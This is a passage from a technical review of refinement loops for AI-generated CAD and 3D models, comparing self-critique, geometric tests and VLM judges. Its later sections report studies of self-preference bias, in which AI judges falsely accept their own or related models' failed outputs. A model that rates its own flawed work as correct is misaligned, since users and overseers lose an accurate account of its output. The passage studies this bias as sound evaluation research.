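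Asking the narrower question seems to matter more than hiding the answers. On a subset of one dataset, removing the Contrast step raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4%. Letting the model see both answers while examining the picture raised false acceptance by only about three percentage points.

When the verdicts were used as feedback over five rounds of revision, average accuracy stayed at about 41% with MirageCheck but fell to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking. Better checking therefore prevented a decline in accuracy but corrected few answers overall. Every method in these experiments used the generator as its own judge, so the results don't show whether a different model would do even better with the same narrow questions.

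For CAD, the method can help only when the picture shows the difference between the two answers. It can help with a missing hole, for example, but not with a mistaken belief about bolt clearance.

### Training a model to repair its own designs

Beyond prompting a model to be critical, developers can show it thousands of its likely mistakes during training and penalize it for overlooking them. In *IterCAD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a single model this way to write CadQuery programs from orthographic engineering drawings, which are flat views of a part from different sides with the dimensions marked. The model writes a program, then decides at each turn whether to revise it or stop, for at most four turns. It works from the drawings and its own earlier output, with no renders or kernel measurements, so it has to check the part by reading its code.

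Training has three stages. The model first learns to write programs from 8,960 drawings. It then trains on 22,000 examples of repair and stopping. Wu and colleagues made the repair examples by adding faults to correct programs, such as an extra hole, a wrong diameter or a bolt circle with the wrong radius. The code still runs with these faults, and the model learns to explain and fix each one. The stopping examples are correct programs, where the right decision is to stop.

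The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the highest reward. Most of the reward depends on the geometry of the finished part. A smaller term discourages the model from stopping too early, which directly penalizes false acceptance in a way that prompting alone does not.

Wu and colleagues trained two base models. The table gives the average IoU on their test drawings.

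| Training | Model revises its draft | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs only | No | 57.4% | 37.4% |
| Writing and repair examples | No | 54.5% | not reported |
| Writing and repair examples | Yes | 60.4% | 28.3% |
| Writing and reinforcement learning | Yes | 64.3% | not reported |
| All three stages | No | 89.9% | 83.2% |
| All three stages | Yes | 91.6% | 85.1% |

The best result, 91.61%, is well above the 80.7% of the strongest earlier system in the comparison. Wu and colleagues' fully trained model reaches 89.91% on its first draft, so checking and revising adds 1.7 points, although they credit self-correction for the lead. Some of those points may come from repairing programs that crash, since the share of programs that run also rose from 98.5% to 99.3%.

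The repair examples and the reinforcement learning worked much better together than separately. For Qwen3-VL-8B, repair examples without reinforcement learning made the results worse, even when the model could revise. Practice at repair, combined with a reward for good parts, seems to have mainly taught the models to write better first drafts.

Checking adds little time. The better model's average running time rose from 0.34 to 0.40 seconds per drawing, and in 90.8% of cases it stopped by the second turn, its first chance to check the draft. Average IoU can't show how many of those accepted drafts were wrong, because small but serious faults barely lower it.

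Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IntroSVG*, trained one model to both generate and critique flat graphics in SVG, a format that stores a picture as code. Unlike IterCAD, the model sees a render of each draft. It scores the render, suggests changes and redraws the picture, for up to three rounds. Over those rounds, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, fell from 29.76 to 26.18 (lower is better). A fixed program computes the FID, so unlike Procedura's score, it doesn't depend on the critic's judgment.

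IntroSVG runs as a single model, but it learned to critique drawings from a separate, more capable one, GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues had an early version of their generator draw pictures for 50,000 prompts, had GPT-4o criticize the results, and trained their own model to imitate those critiques. They also had GPT-4o score 50,000 further drawings and used the scores to train the generator on which ones to prefer.

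IterCAD similarly relied on its reference parts, which supplied the correct answers during training. Both systems use outside judgment during training so that the finished model can work alone. Training also exposes the critic to the kinds of mistakes it will meet, but a separate judge could learn from the same examples, so this benefit doesn't require one model to do both jobs.

### Self-checking without special training

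Wang and colleagues also tried their loop on general-purpose models, using only prompts. After three rounds of self-criticism, FID improved for all three:

| Model | First draft in the loop | After three rounds | Single attempt in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.80 | 36.34 | 37.00 |
| Grok-4 | 41.39 | 32.85 | 33.07 |
| GPT-5 | 35.87 | 32.68 | 34.07 |

Grok-4's gain, apparently the largest, almost disappears when measured against its single attempts in the main comparison, which were much better than its first drafts in this test. The other two models gain only 0.7 and 1.4 points. More rounds didn't always help. GPT-5's pictures matched their prompts better after one round, as measured by CLIP, but lost most of that gain in the third.

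The difference between fixing crashes and fixing shapes is clearer in results with 3D code. In *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), VLMs wrote Blender programs for 212 kinds of object, from furniture to lobsters. Many first attempts failed because the models used commands that didn't match the current version of Blender. When the models could retry up to twice, with their code and the error message in view, the share of programs that ran rose from 69% to 97%. The models could fix most of these errors themselves because the messages showed exactly what had gone wrong.

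Gao and colleagues then let the models work as coding agents that could write, run and edit their programs for 10 to 15 minutes. Almost every program eventually ran, but on objects where both the single attempt and the agent produced a shape, the agent's shapes were no closer to the reference. Average similarity fell by 0.003 for the 3D shapes and 0.010 for the rendered views, on scales where 1 is a perfect match. These agents could stop as soon as they had a working object, so the test doesn't show how they would have done if they had needed a fresh diagnosis before every edit, as Procedura's agents do.

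## The case for measuring the geometry instead

The models Gao and colleagues tested were good at repairing crashed programs because each error message identified the fault. Supporters of a third approach, measuring the geometry, want equally exact feedback on shape. The geometry kernel can measure sizes and holes, and other software can check whether a surface is watertight, meaning it has no gaps. These checks give the same result whichever model made the part and however convincing it looks, so no model's preferences can affect them.

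A few lines of CadQuery are enough to test the flange's bolt holes:

```
rims = flange.faces(">Z").edges("%CIRCLE").vals()
bolts = [e for e in rims if abs(e.radius() - 3.3) < 0.01]
assert len(bolts) == 6
for e in bolts:
    c = e.arcCenter()
    assert abs((c.x**2 + c.y**2) ** 0.5 - 30) < 0.01
```

The first two lines collect the circular edges on the top face and keep those with a radius of 3.3 mm. The test then requires six of them, each centred 30 mm from the axis. It rejects the flange with its holes at 28 mm. But it passes a flange whose six holes are bunched on one side or stop halfway through the disc, because it doesn't check spacing or depth. It also works only if somebody chose the right radius and distance.

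### What a loop can measure without a reference part

Without a correct part for comparison, what a loop can measure depends on what else the user supplies.

| Information available | What software can check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The finished part alone | Whether it is a valid, closed solid, and how many separate pieces it has | A drone frame whose arms don't touch the hub |
| A prompt with dimensions | Sizes, hole counts, spacing and symmetry | A bolt circle of 56 mm instead of 60 mm |
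| An engineering drawing | Whether the part's outlines match the drawing | A slot on the wrong face |
| Loads and materials | Stress and bending | A bracket that is too thin |
| A correct reference part | IoU, Chamfer distance and F1 | A large difference in overall shape |

Checks that examine only the finished part catch the fewest errors. The refinement step in *CAD-Judge* uses only the compiler's error messages, which reveal faults such as an unclosed sketch outline but not misplaced holes.

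Tests based on the prompt, like those of Mallis and colleagues, work best on CAD solids, which store a drilled hole as a single cylindrical face with an exact radius. A mesh, the usual format for objects made in Blender, approximates the same hole with many small flat faces. Software can still measure a mesh's overall size and volume, but it can't reliably count holes by looking for cylindrical faces.

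When the user supplies an engineering drawing, it can take the place of the reference part. Chen and colleagues draw each candidate from the front, top and right, compare its lines with those of the input drawing and keep the lowest of the three scores, because some errors show in only one view. A square hole as wide as the intended round one, for example, differs from it only in the top view. Picking the best of several candidates by this score beat a single attempt on most measures. The method can miss large errors in volume, since filling in the opening of a wheel adds a lot of material but changes hardly any lines.

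Simulation can also test whether a part will do its job. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, a controller program runs the design, measures it and checks it under load. The agent makes the design decisions and repairs the code, so it doesn't evaluate its own work.

Other requirements, such as whether a handle looks comfortable to hold, have no agreed measurement. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) uses Chamfer distance and IoU for its first three levels, where the correct shape is unambiguous. For the fourth, which covers real-world design tasks, it uses a VLM to score whether the design is complete and suitable for its purpose. People check a sample of those scores, partly in case the VLM overrates designs by models from its own family.

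Even when a reference exists, geometric scores and a VLM judge's scores can disagree. *RealCADBench* (2026) found only a weak correlation between IoU and its VLM judge's scores on assemblies, although it compared just eight system configurations. The judge compares the design with the user's input instead of the reference part, so a disagreement doesn't show which score is wrong.

### Who writes the tests

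In Mallis and colleagues' system, a language model turns the prompt into tests. These tests can repeat the model's own errors, because a generator that uses the wrong bolt clearance will also write a test for the wrong clearance.

Mallis and colleagues measured how many faults such tests catch by having language models deliberately break correct parts, for instance by removing a feature or changing a dimension. The first tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote caught 64% of the broken parts for detailed prompts and 55% for vaguer ones. Up to four rounds of revision, with feedback from running the tests on a correct part and on other broken parts, raised these figures to 79% and 73%. A refinement loop has no correct part to test against, so its results would probably be closer to the initial 64% and 55%, which correspond to false-acceptance rates of 36% and 45%. Real mistakes may also be harder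 to catch than deliberate ones.

The tests can also reject good parts. In a trial on 200 vaguer prompts, Sonnet wrote 2,543 tests that ran. Before any revision, 240 of them failed the correct reference part, an average of more than one wrong test per prompt.

Mallis and colleagues then had each generator write its own tests and use the results to revise its part. The table gives the share of parts that passed every test in their benchmark.

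| Feedback to the generator | GPT-5.2, detailed prompts | GPT-5.2, vaguer prompts | Sonnet 4.6, detailed prompts | Sonnet 4.6, vaguer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 48.0% | 69.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Error messages and four renders | 48.5% | 69.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Its own tests | 50.0% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| Its own tests and logged measurements | 51.5% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 81.0% |

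The logged measurements describe the part at intermediate steps, so the generator can use them to locate errors in the construction. With them, Sonnet gained 4.5 and 9.5 percentage points over error messages alone, while GPT-5.2 gained only 3.5 and 0.5. Sonnet also wrote the benchmark's tests, so the tests it wrote for feedback may have resembled the ones used to grade it. GPT-5.2's smaller gains are therefore the safer estimate of what test feedback adds.

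Renders made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's benchmark results, though the benchmark's tests would miss any improvement in appearance that they didn't cover. GPT-5.2 had to interpret the images of its own work, whereas CADSmith had a separate judge inspect the images alongside Barkley and colleagues' kernel measurements. Removing the images from CADSmith led to a few very bad parts.

The best evidence for the tests is their agreement with human judgments. Five annotators opened 125 generated parts in CAD software and decided whether each one met its prompt. Mallis and colleagues then calculated how often each automatic score ranked an accepted part above a rejected one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Their tests reached 85%, compared with 68% for an earlier VLM-based score, 67% for Chamfer distance and 59% for CLIP. The annotators rejected only 27 parts, so the exact figures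 are uncertain, but the gap is large. However, these were the benchmark's revised tests, and a refinement loop would have to use rougher ones.

### One loop with and without a VLM

In July 2026, de Curtò and colleagues compared measurement alone with measurement plus a VLM, using the same 97 problems and seven generators for both. Each generator fills in a structured description of a plate, box, cylinder or L-bracket instead of writing CAD code, and a fixed program builds the mesh. The generators' instructions list the correct hole sizes for common bolts, including 6.6 mm for M6, which removes the systematic error in the flange example without a judge.

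In the first version, called IterTracer, all the feedback comes from fixed calculations. Software checks the format of the description, whether it produces a mesh, and whether the features match a stored answer. It also takes measurements from the renders, such as how many holes are visible and how close they are to an edge. The second version, IterVision, keeps these checks and adds the VLM's comments and match score. The overall scores, each between 0 and 1, are:

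IterTracer = 0.25 × format + 0.15 × mesh + 0.20 × features + 0.40 × visual measurements

IterVision = 0.20 × format + 0.10 × mesh + 0.20 × features + 0.30 × visual measurements + 0.20 × VLM match

| Generator | IterTracer score | IterVision score | Meshes built, IterTracer (of 97) | Meshes built, IterVision (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.889 | 0.850 | 96 | 96 |
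| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.885 | 0.846 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.885 | 0.842 | 96 | 97 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.678 | 0.561 | 67 | 53 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.575 | 0.552 | 48 | 47 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 0.411 | 0.401 | 26 | 28 |

The total score in IterVision now includes the VLM's match scores, which are low, so the lower totals don't mean that the parts got worse. De Curtò and colleagues focus instead on how much each version improved over its rounds. For the four strong generators, the median gain was 0.025 with measurements alone and about 0.07 with the VLM. GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1, which had more to fix, gained 0.16 to 0.18 with measurements alone and 0.19 to 0.21 with the VLM.

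The best versions also came at different stages. With measurements alone, the strong generators usually peaked after one revision and then got worse. With the VLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3 produced their best version in the second or third revision for most problems. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that measurements fix clear violations in one pass, while written comments support further improvement.

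The different formulas make that conclusion doubtful. If the VLM's match score rises by 0.2 during refinement, the overall score rises by 0.04 even if every measurement stays the same. That would account for nearly all of the difference between 0.025 and 0.07. The match score also varies somewhat at random, and keeping the best of four versions turns some of that variation into an apparent gain. A fair test would score the final parts from both versions with the same formula, preferably one that excludes the VLM.

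The number of meshes is one result that both versions measure the same way. Across all seven generators, it fell from 525 with measurements alone to 512 with the VLM, mostly because of GLM-4.5. So the VLM didn't help on this measure, although the count can include meshes with the wrong shape.

The drone frame that Opus approved despite its loose arms shows a judge accepting a defective shape more clearly than INTELLECT-3's results do. INTELLECT-3 had the lowest overall score and produced a mesh for fewer than a third of the problems, yet its VLM match score rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds, well above the other generators' scores. De Curtò and colleagues infer that the VLM gave high scores to the appearance of shapes that failed mesh validation. But a design fails their mesh check when the program can't build a mesh, which should leave nothing to render. The average may cover only the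 few parts that did render, which were probably the easier ones.

Fixed measurements keep out the generator's preferences, but they still depend on the assumptions of the people who chose them. The feature check in this study uses a stored list of the correct holes and dimensions for each problem, which a user's prompt wouldn't include. One of the visual measurements is the share of the surrounding rectangle that a part fills when seen from above. A perfect plain disc fills only 78.5% of it, so it loses about 0.026 from its IterTracer score for being round. This may explain part of why cylinders score 0.04 to 0.07 lower than plates and brackets. The revision instructions also require rounded edges if the part has none, even if the user didn't ask for them.

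### When the judge sets the standard

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi recommend the opposite in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (June 2026). They argue for using VLM judges because geometric statistics are a poor substitute. Their study covers 60 scanned objects. Two programs, Stable Fast 3D and TripoSR, each turned a photo of every object into a mesh. The researchers then made a damaged copy of each mesh by deleting some of its faces, which gave four versions and six possible pairs per object.

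Asaria and colleagues had two small open VLMs from different families, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, pick the better of two meshes using renders from 24 fixed views. About 26% of the raw verdicts flipped when the two meshes swapped places. To correct for this, they showed each pair in both orders and discarded the verdict if it changed. In one example, the correction raised the measured agreement between judges from 33% to 71%.

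After the correction, the two judges agreed on 83% of the 120 pairs that both judged, a kappa of 0.66. These figures leave out the discarded verdicts, which probably came from the closest comparisons. A refinement loop can't always skip close comparisons, because two successive versions of a part are often very similar.

The researchers then tested whether cheaper scores could predict InternVL3's verdicts on 262 pairs. One score combined statistics about the health of the mesh, such as whether it is watertight and whether its surface passes through itself. It matched the judge on 62% of pairs. CLIP similarity matched it on 48%, no better than a coin toss. The results varied widely by type of pair:

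| Meshes compared | Pairs | Geometry matched the judge | The two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Fast 3D and TripoSR, both intact | 43 | 91% | 95% |
| TripoSR, intact and damaged | 50 | 80% | 97% |
| Stable Fast 3D and TripoSR, at least one damaged | 119 | 53% | 72% |
| Stable Fast 3D, intact and damaged | 50 | 40% | 82% |

Asaria and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as the truth, and they didn't run the optional human check they had planned. But the right answer is known for the 100 pairs that compare a mesh with a copy of itself that has pieces missing. The geometry statistics always favoured the intact mesh, while the judge favoured it in 60 pairs (80% of the TripoSR pairs and 40% of the Stable Fast 3D pairs). The researchers counted the other 40 pairs against the geometry statistics, although the judge was wrong. Counting those pairs in favour of the statistics would raise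 the 62% to about 77%, slightly above the 75% target set in advance.

They suggest that the damage to the Stable Fast 3D meshes was hard to see because those meshes are already open shells, and they exclude that group from their argument. An invisible hole may not count as a fault if only appearance matters, but it does in a part that somebody has to print. The two judges also agreed on 82% of these pairs while doing no better than chance at finding the intact mesh, so agreement between judges from different families doesn't prove that they are right.

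The study has limited relevance to the flange. Its test favored mesh statistics, because deleted faces are exactly the kind of fault they detect. A flange with misplaced holes would pass all of those checks. Asaria and colleagues tested general signs of a well-formed mesh, but not whether an object met stated requirements, and checking that is the main strength of measurement in CAD.

### Ranking models and judging one part

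Gao and colleagues compared automatic scores with human opinion, and one score agreed with it very closely. Visitors to their website rotate two grey 3D objects that different models built from the same prompt, then vote for the better one. The researchers used about 3,100 votes to give 12 models Elo ratings, which rise when a model's objects win. They also rendered each object from four angles and compared the renders with reference views using SigLIP-2, a model that measures how similar two pictures are. The models' average SigLIP-2 scores had a correlation of 0.964 with their Elo ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

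This seems to contradict the 48% for CLIP, an earlier model of the same kind. Part of the difference may come from the reference views, which a loop that starts from text doesn't have. More importantly, the 0.964 is for averages over many objects, while the 48% is for verdicts on single pairs. Gao and colleagues tested four VLM judges on single pairs from their website. When both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.54.

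Averaging can turn weak verdicts into a good ranking. Suppose model A makes the better object 70% of the time, and a score picks the better object 62% of the time, with random mistakes. The score then favours A on this share of objects:

0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.38 = 54.8%

For one object, that is only slightly better than chance. But random mistakes mostly cancel out over many objects, so A comes out ahead about 91% of the time over 212 objects, the number in Gao and colleagues' benchmark, and more than 99% of the time over 1,000.

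Collecting more verdicts from a judge doesn't cancel its systematic mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of text answers on which people had already voted. All five agreed poorly with the individual votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. But two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.967. GPT-6 Luna, which strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, reached only 0.217.

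Some of the disagreement in both studies comes from the voters, since a single vote records one person's taste. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts to match the overall human preference for 22 of 23 pairs of systems, while eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes. A low kappa against single votes can therefore make a judge look worse than it is.

A high correlation can also hide mistakes in ranking models of similar quality. Gao and colleagues' 12 models differ so widely that, based on their Elo ratings, the highest-rated would beat the lowest about 89% of the time. Among three models in the middle, SigLIP-2 ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 second and Gemini 3 Flash third. The human ratings reverse that order, although the gaps are small on both scales.

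A refinement loop usually has to choose between two versions that are at least that close. Gao and colleagues also tested refinement, letting models inspect renders of their own objects and rewrite the code. When the models worked from reference images, the revisions lowered the average SigLIP-2 score for four of the five models. But when the researchers looked at a sample of the revisions whose scores had dropped, several looked better than the originals.

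## Do models rate their own outputs too highly?

Suppose two models each build a flange for each of the same 100 prompts. Model A gets 80 right and model B gets 50 right. If their mistakes are independent, only A's flange is correct on 40 prompts and only B's is correct on 10. A perfect judge would therefore pick A's flange in 80% of those 50 cases. If A is the judge and picks its own flange in 80% of them, that is no evidence of bias.

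Early studies could not easily tell whether models favoured their own outputs out of bias or because those outputs were better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had language models judge chatbot answers and described a "self-enhancement bias" toward a judge's own answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues studied news summaries and proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports that in that study GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without any training for the task. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' self-preference also grew. But summaries have no answer key, so it was hard to check whether the models' own were better.

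### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where the right answer is known: mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions, and short programs that software can test. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without the models' names.

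Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and the answers they chose were usually correct. The researchers measured this on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model, chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. On the other two tasks, the figure for the largest Qwen and Llama models was between 81% and 89%.

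But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the model's own answer is correct in 960. If it chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, about 97% of its choices of its own answer are right, even though it also chooses its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

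The second figure matters more for a refinement loop because the judge is there to catch wrong designs. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned step by step before voting, and even less often when they had been trained to reason at length.

### The DBG score

Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used "gold judgments" instead, which combine the votes of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

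DBG = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick that answer

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself. It gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 percentage points. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' ratings without the gold judges would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

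The gold judgments are rough. When people judged 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they gave the larger model 63% of the wins, close to the gold judges' 66%. But the people and the gold judges agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, a kappa of about 0.43. DBG scores of one or two points are therefore too small to mean much.

Larger models had scores closer to zero. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a small model could also get a high score by judging badly. If the gold judges gave its answers 8% of the wins and it picked winners at random, it would give its own answers 50% and score 42 points without favouring them.

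The conclusion can be compatible with Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that stronger models favor their own answers more when those answers are wrong, although the two seem to conflict. The DBG score averages over all pairs, and a strong model's answer is often the better one, so a judge could favor nearly all its wrong answers and still score near zero if it gives few of them.

### Favouritism or poor judgment

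A model that solves a problem incorrectly may accept the same wrong answer from any source. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's own answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They applied the control to four earlier studies, including Panickssery et al. and both Chen et al. papers. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured.

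The average hides large differences between judges. The table gives some of their results.

| Judge and task | Support for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
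| Qwen2.5-72B, programs | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |

On the news summaries that had helped start the debate, GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries less than it supported other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the apparent bias remained after the control. Those results are based on only 20 to 50 wrong answers per task, because the model made few mistakes.

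The results were similar when the substitute contained the same wrong answer as the judge's own output, so a shared misconception probably doesn't explain all of the remaining bias. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced bias less reliably under this control, and it made some Qwen judges more biased.

### Judging one output at a time

These studies all ask the judge to choose between two answers, but a refinement loop usually shows it one design. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested yes-or-no judgments of single outputs. In one experiment, 12 judges decided whether programs would pass particular tests. There were 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems, and running the programs gave the right answers. The researchers calculated

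ratio = false-acceptance rate for the judge's own failures / average false-acceptance rate for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also calculated it for failures by other models in the judge's family.

| Judge | Ratio for its own failures | Ratio for its family's failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
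| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, despite its high ratio. A judge that accepts 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20, but it may still be better than one that accepts half of all failures.

Mistakes by a model that programs well are also harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15. For gpt-oss-120B, it fell to between 1 and 2 on the hardest programs. On a different test with simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above it.

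The family results matter for CADSmith, where Claude Opus judges parts generated by Claude Sonnet. The experiment didn't include Opus, but Haiku was almost as lenient toward Sonnet's failures as toward its own, so a judge from the generator's family may be much less independent than it appears. On the simple instructions, self-preference was much weaker when the judge rated one answer at a time than when it chose between two.

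### Judges that see images

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 1, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

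Some judges score more generously than others, and some models write better captions. The Philautia-Eval method removes both differences by standardising the average scores twice, first for each judge across all the models whose captions it scored, then for each caption-writing model across all the judges. Standardising a set of scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.

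The table shows the method applied to three invented models. Each cell gives the raw average, the result after standardising by judge, and the final score.

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.00 → −1.41 | 0.60 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.70 → 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.80 → 1.22 → 1.22 | 0.50 → −1.22 → −1.22 |
| Model C | 0.50 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 0.60 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 0.55 → 0.00 → 1.41 |

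Judge A's scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.163, so the 0.90 it gives itself standardises to 1.22. The three judges' standardised scores in the top row are 1.22, 0 and 1.22, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Standardising these again turns A's 1.22 into 0.71.

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each model's score for itself. All three scores are positive, so each judge rates its own captions higher than the average judge does, after adjusting for how high its ratings are overall. C has the highest self-score, 1.41, although it gives its own captions a rating of only 0.55, lower than the rating B gives them. C's self-score is high because it ranks its own captions second, while the other two judges rank them last.

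A judge with a positive diagonal value may still be right, since C's captions might deserve second place. The value also doesn't show how large the overrating is in raw points, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the other judges nearly agree. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is the square root of 11, or about 3.32, which a judge gets whenever the other 11 agree exactly and it gives a higher rating, however small the difference.

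In the real data, all 12 self-scores were positive, both with and without the human captions. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, all 12 would be positive only about once in 4,096 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives the scores their captions received from Pomms, a panel of judges described below.

| Model | Self-score with human captions | Self-score without them | Pomms score without them |
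|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.67 |

InternVL's score is near the maximum, so almost no other judge rated its captions as highly as it did. Giving the judges human captions lowered some self-scores and raised others, so good reference answers don't reliably correct the bias. The scores also depend on which judges are included. Removing LLaVA-1.5, which rated Qwen's captions unusually low, raises Qwen's score from 0.49 to 0.93.

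One example resembles a false acceptance in a refinement loop. Gemini described stacked wood in a photograph as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0, compared with its average of 0.76 for its own captions. Gemini may have misread the picture the same way when writing the caption and when judging it, which would be self-confirmation rather than a preference for its own style.

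### Preferences within model families

Koyama and colleagues also checked whether related models favor one another. Four of the 12 models use Qwen language models, and nine of the 12 scores these four gave one another were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had more positive scores. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because 12 coin tosses would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

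LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in the LLaVA family, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One later model reuses a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, and the other builds on data from that later model's line. The reused parts and data could explain the preference, but the researchers didn't test this by training models with and without them.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, even though they come from different companies. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that bias may persist because different families train on overlapping text.

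### Panels of judges

Koyama and colleagues' remedy, Pomms, combines the scores of several models. The researchers chose the models and their weights to match human ratings of captions, training on about 26,000 rated examples. The version in the table combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. Its overall self-preference score was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone.

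Less biased judges didn't always agree more closely with people. The researchers compared each judge's ranking with human ratings, scoring perfect agreement as 100. On one dataset, the five-model panel scored 56.4 and GPT-4o scored 56.1. On another, the panel scored 59.0 and GPT-4o scored 61.5. A three-model panel of GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle2 beat GPT-4o on both, with 56.6 and 62.7, and its self-preference score was still only 0.45. The three-model panel looks like the better choice for a refinement loop, and it is cheaper to run.

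Self-preference also falls partly because Philautia-Eval treats the average judge as neutral, and a panel's scores tend to be close to that average. If all the judges miss the same fault, the panel will miss it too and still appear unbiased.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limit in their method, which trains a small neural network to move each judge's ratings toward the consensus. Before the correction, judges on one set of questions rated their own outputs anywhere from 38% below to 90% above the ratings that other judges gave them. GPT-4o was at the low end, so not every model overrates its own outputs. On a second set of questions, which the network had not trained on, the range was −21% to 56% before the correction and −15% to 4% after it. The judges' average correlation with human ratings also rose, from 0.65 to 0.81.

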